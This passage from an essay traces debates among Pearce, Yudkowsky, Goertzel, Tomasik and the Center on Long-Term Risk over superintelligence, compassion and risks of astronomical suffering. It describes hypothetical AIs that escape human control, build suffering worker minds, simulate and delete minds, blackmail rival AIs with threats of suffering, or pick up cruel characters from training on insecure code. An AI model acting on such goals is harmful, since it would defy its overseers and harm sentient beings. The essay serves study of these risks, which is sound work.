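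Yudkowsky warned that he was near the limit of what he could say with confidence. He suggested that heroin users do want the drug again once it has worn off, and that a being who had lost all capacity for desire might not be happy at all.

Pearce's evidence counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's account, but it also weakens Pearce's own. If bliss can occur without any wish for more of it, then perhaps agony can occur without any wish for it to stop. A mind with complete empathy might then feel all the suffering in the world and do nothing to help. Another commenter, who was fairly sympathetic to Pearce, noticed this gap and brought up the philosopher David Lewis's idea of "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but lacks its usual effects on behaviour.

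### The paperclip fetishist

In other comments reprinted in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce imagined a man whom scientists have conditioned, with electrodes and indoctrination, to value paperclips above everything. Pearce expected that the man, if intelligent, would study his own brain and find that paperclips seem precious to him only because his idea of them is connected to his pleasure centres. He would also find that cutting the connection removes the appeal, and would conclude that paperclips had never mattered in themselves. Pearce thought agony was different, because its badness does not depend on a connection to an outside object.

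Learning where a value comes from does not always weaken it, though. A mother who reads that hormones helped create her love for her children usually still loves them, and would refuse a drug that would end that love. A machine that is not motivated by pleasure would also find no connection between its values and pleasure.

Pearce recognised the second problem when Yudkowsky explained what he meant. Pearce had first thought the institute was worried about unconscious machines, and the suggestion that a paperclip maximiser might understand feelings had confused him. He now argued that if an unconscious machine somehow came across consciousness, the discovery would be so "momentous" that the machine might revise its goals and give up all its paperclips for more bliss. Judged by the goals it already had, however, giving up its paperclips would be a terrible choice.

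Some of the dispute was about the meaning of "superintelligent". Pearce wrote that a paperclip maximiser that knew nothing of agony or bliss was "not superintelligent in any sense I can recognise", and asked whether it was really "polymorphic malware", meaning harmful software that keeps changing its form. A very capable program could still be an enormous danger under either name.

### The sources of the objections

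Pearce raised several objections to the institute's position, most of which did not depend on his expectation that a superintelligence would be compassionate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised the institute in 2010, and his objections did not depend on that expectation either.

| Objection | Who raised it | Does it assume a compassionate superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A mind that knew what suffering is would not be indifferent to it | Pearce, Jonatas Müller | Yes |
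| AI should serve every being that can feel | Pearce | No |
| Digital computers will never be conscious minds | Pearce | No |
| Male aggression is the greater underlying danger | Pearce | No |
| The institute had not set out a clear argument, and nobody builds a mind by picking one at random | Goertzel | No |

The objection about serving all sentient beings comes from abolitionist ethics, but it criticizes the goal without denying the danger. Pearce told one commenter, who was not interested in reducing animal suffering, that it was ironic to belong to a community that worried about how a vastly superior intelligence would treat humbler beings while thinking that the fate of humbler beings did not matter. This criticism is strongest if the worry is reasonable. Pearce also told Yudkowsky that getting a powerful mind to be friendly to simpler ones was, as he understood it, "right at the heart"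 of the institute's mission.

The objection about computers comes from Pearce's theory of consciousness. A person who sees and hears a dog bark experiences a single dog, although different brain cells handle the shape and the sound. Philosophers call the question of how the brain combines them the binding problem, and nobody knows the answer. Pearce believes the brain uses quantum effects that ordinary computers do not, so he expects those computers to remain "zombies".

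He made a testable prediction. If experimenters could examine the brain on timescales shorter than a trillionth of a second, he expected them to find patterns that perfectly matched the objects people experience, while his critics expected noise. He acknowledged that he might be wrong. But even if the experiment proved him right, it would show only that digital computers lack something brains have, not that computers need it to carry out a plan that kills people.

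Goertzel is a useful comparison because he was part of the transhumanist movement. In January 2011, Pearce described him to Vallinder as a hands-on AI programmer and the chair of the association that Pearce and Bostrom had founded. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel complained about the missing argument. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly before building it, and expected to learn more from experiments with early systems.

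These objections do not depend on whether pain is bad in itself. Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine that Pearce doubted could become a true superintelligence, yet both resisted the institute's conclusion. Transhumanists could therefore resist it without believing that intelligence brings compassion.

### Cooperation with the institute's side

Pearce did not treat the people who worried about AI as opponents. In the same interview, he credited Bostrom with doing more than anyone to make existential risk a rigorous academic subject rather than "populist doom-mongering". When he introduced newcomers to transhumanism, he tried to make the best case he could for extreme superintelligence, including the institute's conception of it as well as Kurzweil's and his own.

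He also helped present the institute's ideas to academic readers by co-writing the overview of the 2012 Springer collection that published both sides. While the book was being prepared, he told LessWrong readers he worried that casual readers would miss how radically Kurzweil's view of the Singularity differed from the institute's. He asked whether Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had ever debated directly, and what else the overview should include. In 2013 he announced that he would speak at the book's launch on 11 May. He hoped somebody would be there to put the institute's case, but feared that "a consensus may prove elusive".

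His 2011 talk is also less dismissive of the institute than his ranking of risks might suggest. On the slide about whether a kind of "hug drug" could tame an AI, Pearce asks, "What happens if empathetic Superintelligence goes FOOM?" (FOOM is LessWrong slang for explosive self-improvement.) The slide's first reference is the institute's website. On his last slide he asks, without answering, whether life is destined for an "autistic intelligence explosion", an empathetic one, or both.

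Abolitionist ideas gave Pearce an additional reason to be afraid, this time of people who shared his wish to make the world happier. He wrote that if he thought an intelligence explosion from a single AI was likely, and did not particularly want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who were classical utilitarians as "a source of severe existential risk".

### How much the expectation explains

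Pearce's comments help show how much his resistance depended on the expectation of compassion. In one, he suggested treating two kinds of mind separately. For biological minds that feel pleasure and pain, he thought there was a strong case that rational agents would tend to phase out suffering. He admitted that he still struggled with the whole idea of hypothetical paperclip maximisers. But if such machines were feasible and even probable, he wrote, "I agree the Orthogonality thesis is most likely true."

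This suggests that Pearce's doubts about computers mattered more than his hopes for compassion. If he had stopped expecting enhanced humans to be kind but kept his view of computers, he would still have had little reason to fear a runaway machine. By his own account, he would have accepted the institute's central thesis about superintelligent paperclip maximisers if he had changed his mind about computers and come to expect such machines.

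The two beliefs are not fully independent, since both come from his view that a mind must experience things to understand them. He also used the compassion argument against the paperclip maximiser whenever someone told him that it did understand pain. So the expectation explains part of his resistance, but probably the smaller part.

It explains even less in Jonatas Müller's case, since he shared the institute's fear that people might build a dangerous machine by mistake.

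Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who became less cautious because he expected superintelligence to be ethical. In the thread under *Decision Theory FAQ*, he attributed the view he was attacking to Pearce and to "Eliezer circa 1996". In another comment, almost certainly his, the writer recalls reading about motivation on one of Pearce's websites at sixteen and adds, "I used to be a Pearcean". He may have exaggerated the resemblance, since in 1996 he was not sure that pleasure was what mattered. But like Pearce, he expected a superintelligence to be ethical, and he was in a hurry to see one built because he did not share Pearce's doubts about computers.

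## Suffering reducers who expected superintelligence to increase suffering

Brian Tomasik, an American essayist with a degree in computer science, gives reducing suffering at least as much priority as Pearce does, but he thinks a future with superintelligence will probably contain more suffering. After corresponding with Pearce in 2006, he set up a website for his essays on utilitarianism. In a 2009 essay he argued that the suffering of wild animals deserves much more attention because there are so many of them. He then began to worry that people or their machines would spread wild-animal suffering beyond Earth.

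### Tomasik's forecast

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimated a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He revised the essay until 2019, so some of its arguments may be later than 2011. The estimate is a personal judgement and covers only suffering. He accepted that settlement might well increase happiness too, so a classical utilitarian could agree with the forecast and still favour settlement.

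He described several ways this could happen. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, most of which would die in pain soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Some enthusiasts want to send capsules of simple life to distant planets, where animals might eventually evolve.

A superintelligence could also create suffering inside computers. To estimate how common alien life is, it might simulate evolution on a vast number of planets, and the simulated animals would feel pain if they were detailed enough. It might also simulate wars to find out how to win them. Even its ordinary software could create suffering if it included programs that learn from reward and punishment much as animals do. Tomasik calls such programs "suffering subroutines".

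Tomasik doubted that a paperclip maximiser would reduce suffering, even though it would destroy any wild animals it came across. He argued that a generally intelligent machine would have reason to do science, perhaps with experiments on creatures that can feel, and would need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. He thought some paperclip maximisers would cause much more suffering than a friendly AI and others less. For someone who prioritises reducing suffering, a lifeless universe of paperclips would be better than one where the factory robots were in pain.

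Pearce hopes our descendants will send "cosmic rescue missions" to suffering creatures on other planets. Tomasik liked the idea but pointed out that nobody has found any such creatures, that most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists might want to leave it alone. He also thought the missions would not reduce total suffering even if every planet within reach needed one, because life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy.

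Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that captured 1% of that light would have about 20 million times as much energy as falls on Earth. If it used most of that energy to run minds, suffering would have to be extremely rare among them for total suffering to fall. This is probably Tomasik's best argument, since it requires no malice or even much carelessness. But it depends on computers being able to suffer, which Pearce denies.

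### Aliens and compromise

If humans didn't settle space, aliens might settle our part of the universe instead, and they might be crueller than we are. Tomasik gave an illustration in which aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and a civilisation with human values would cause 0.5. If humans were certain to keep control of their own future, settling space would then lead to less expected suffering than staying at home whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50%.

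But humans might lose control to a rogue AI, or competition might make them less compassionate. If the chance of this is 50%, and the result is as bad as settlement by aliens, the expected suffering from Earth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. Humans should then settle space only if the chance of alien settlement is above 75%, and Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident.

He also considered that a rogue AI might cause more or less suffering than ordinary aliens, who would be as likely as humans to build one. The threshold would be 50% if the AI caused no suffering and about 95% if it caused 10 units. He acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, and gave this as a main reason for staying uncertain about whether settlement would be good or bad.

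Tomasik wanted suffering reducers to make a deal with the people who want to settle space, even though someone who expects such a bad future might be tempted by the empty world that critics of negative utilitarianism warn about. The suffering reducers would stop opposing settlement, and in return the settlers would take more precautions against suffering. He thought opponents had only a tiny chance of preventing settlement, but a much better chance of getting part of what they wanted through a compromise. The compromise would also turn out well if his forecast was wrong.

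Tomasik supported this with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. The most successful programs were never the first to stop cooperating. He also feared that if suffering reducers became known as enemies of technology, people would start to despise concern about suffering, which nearly everyone now shares.

### The Foundational Research Institute

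Tomasik started a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. He co-founded it that month as the Foundational Research Institute. It was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that also organised effective altruists in German-speaking countries.

The institute had moved to London by March 2020, when it renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It explained that the old name sounded grandiose for a small research group and that "institute" is a legally protected word in Britain (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with charity work or activism, but it still aimed to reduce risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks.

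Sotala and Gloor gave the institute's fullest academic account of these risks in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They cited Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10 trillion trillion minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in agony, the minds in agony would outnumber all humans ever born by about 100,000 to one.

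Sotala and Gloor distinguished three kinds of bad outcome. In an "astronomical" outcome, the minds in agony might be a small minority of a mostly happy population. In a "net" outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two in exchange for enough happiness elsewhere or later, but not the third.

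They argued that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability. The argument about severity is strong for anyone who thinks some lives are worse than death. They gave no figures for probability, and supported that claim by describing several plausible ways a superintelligence could cause such an outcome or fail to prevent it.

### How a superintelligence could cause suffering

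The first route that Sotala and Gloor discuss is Tomasik's suffering subroutines. Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides their behaviour, so pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker robots might build them to feel pain for the same reason. It might leave out joy. According to one psychological theory, joy mainly encourages creatures to play and so develop new skills, which workers with fixed tasks might not need.

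This could happen even if the superintelligence disliked suffering. One that followed classical utilitarianism would want to settle space quickly, because by Bostrom's estimate each second of delay loses the equivalent of 100 trillion potential lives. Taking one extra day to design painless robots would lose more than 8 million trillion, so the superintelligence might send robots that suffer instead.

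The second route is "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating minds inside a computer. A superintelligence might simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them to learn psychology, and then delete them. It might also create suffering minds to blackmail another AI that cared about them. Some people might also mistreat minds in this way if the first superintelligence gave everyone alive a planet or galaxy to rule as they liked.

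The third is "flawed realization", in which a superintelligence gets human values mostly right but makes a serious mistake. Some doctors in Victorian London objected to anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper sexual dreams. A machine that learned its values from such people might prioritize propriety over relieving pain. Sotala and Gloor warned that a small error of this kind could lead to far more suffering than a goal unrelated to people.

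The simplest such error would be a reversed sign. If a machine had learned exactly what people value and was meant to produce as much of it as possible, one misplaced minus sign would make it produce the opposite. Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that designers might avoid this by never giving the machine a full description of human values. He and the institute's researchers therefore shared an interest in making mistakes less terrible.

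### How a superintelligence could prevent suffering

Sotala and Gloor also thought that a superintelligence might be the best protection against s-risks. If it became powerful enough to overrule everyone else, it could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to.

A superintelligence could, for instance, stop competition from causing widespread misery. Suppose that most workers in the future are software copies of human minds, and that anxious copies work harder than contented ones. Companies that used contented copies would go out of business, even if every manager disliked the result. A superintelligence could forbid anxious copies everywhere, so that companies using contented copies would not be at a disadvantage. The economist Robin Hanson expects the copies to be generally happy anyway, but Sotala and Gloor replied that this depends on happy workers being the most profitable.

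A superintelligence could also protect people and simulated minds from deliberate cruelty. Advanced technology might let a government keep criminals alive to torment them indefinitely, or let players hunt conscious characters in computer games. Popular games already involve killing thousands of opponents, so victims could far outnumber players.

Sotala and Gloor considered an argument by Ben West that most people are "not evil, just lazy". Like Pearce in 2009, West thought that factory farming could end if meat grown from cells became cheap enough. The argument's weakness, which West acknowledged, is that the cheapest way of getting what people want may sometimes involve suffering. For example, games might be better with conscious opponents.

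All of this help depends on the superintelligence's goals. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommended ordinary work on AI alignment, since most humans do not want vast amounts of suffering. They also proposed fail-safes, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety test.

They saw a problem with making suffering reduction the fallback goal, though it seems an obvious choice. If there were several superintelligences, the others could threaten to create suffering whenever they wanted a concession from the one that cared about it. Abolitionists face the same problem, because a superintelligence that felt every pain as its own would be an ideal target for blackmail unless it had no rivals or could make threats useless.

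### The disagreement with Pearce

These researchers borrowed a good deal from Pearce. Sotala and Gloor suggested studying whether minds could run on gradients of bliss, because a superintelligence whose workers were such minds would not need suffering subroutines. An old team page of the Center on Long-Term Risk lists Pearce and Tomasik among the unpaid advisers who reviewed and contributed to the center's work.

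They did not share his view of intelligence and compassion. Tomasik saw simplicity as a reason to doubt that moral truths exist, and thought that a superintelligence need not care about them if they did. He pointed out that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat. Sotala and Gloor argued that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence that has no equals and so gains nothing by getting along with others. Both arguments fit the orthogonality thesis, which all three writers accept.

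They also disagreed with Pearce about computers' capacity to suffer. If he is right, a digital subroutine cannot suffer much, if at all. He conceded to Raal that if he was wrong, it would "profoundly affect the abolitionist project", but said he was personally unworried. Tomasik doubts there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious physical systems. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in a large part of the physical universe.

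Even if Pearce is right about digital computers, he still has some reason to worry. He told Raal that binding experiences into a unified mind is "hugely computationally powerful", so a superintelligence that needed capable workers might build biological or quantum ones, which by his own account could suffer. Spreading wild animals to other planets would be just as bad whether or not he is right about digital computers.

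The two sides draw different practical conclusions. Pearce wants to begin by changing the genes that set mood and sensitivity to pain. Tomasik pointed out that making a planet habitable would probably take at least thousands of years, while he expected human-level AI within a few hundred. If AI determines who controls the future, a genetic programme that takes centuries may not have time to finish. Starting with genes makes more sense if digital minds can't suffer and machines stay under human control.

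### The Center on Long-Term Risk since 2025

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, which includes its 2026 research fellows, still lists Tomasik as an adviser. Pearce is no longer listed, and the page gives no reason. Sotala and Gloor are not listed either, so their 2017 paper may not reflect what they or the centre think now. Tomasik's 70% estimate is also at least seven years old.

The centre now concentrates on AI. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it described two lines of research, which it continued in the first half of 2026. One is about how language models acquire undesirable characters, including the effect that Betley and colleagues found when they trained a model to write insecure code. This matters for s-risks because a superintelligence with a cruel character might cause suffering on purpose, whereas an indifferent one would cause it only when that served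 its goals.

The other line of research is about threats. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how AIs bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if their negotiations fail, each will carry out a harmless substitute for whatever it had threatened to do. They could bargain just as hard, but nobody would suffer if they failed. Such agreements would partly solve the problem of blackmail, if the AIs could trust each other to keep them.

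The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, also works on s-risks. Tobias Baumann, who co-founded it with Magnus Vinding, is now also a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk. His *Avoiding the Worst*, which he discussed on Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, sets out ways to prevent s-risks.

### What would change their priorities

Tomasik said he would look more favourably on settling space if it seemed very likely that less compassionate aliens would otherwise take our place. A discovery in physics or neuroscience might also change his mind. If common physical processes turned out to contain suffering, and an advanced civilisation could redesign them without much harm to anything else, he thought most people would support doing so. He also allowed that his values might be mistaken, which was a reason to want a civilisation that would think carefully about ethics.

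Sotala and Gloor considered what it takes to suffer a major uncertainty. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence could easily create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, suffering subroutines may be less common. Nobody yet knows how to test a program for suffering.

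The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that research on s-risks began only recently and may identify other likely causes of them. The centre's staff are also unsure whether their projects will help. According to the 2025 review, many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, and the centre has been developing tools to judge whether its research on characters and threats could make things worse.
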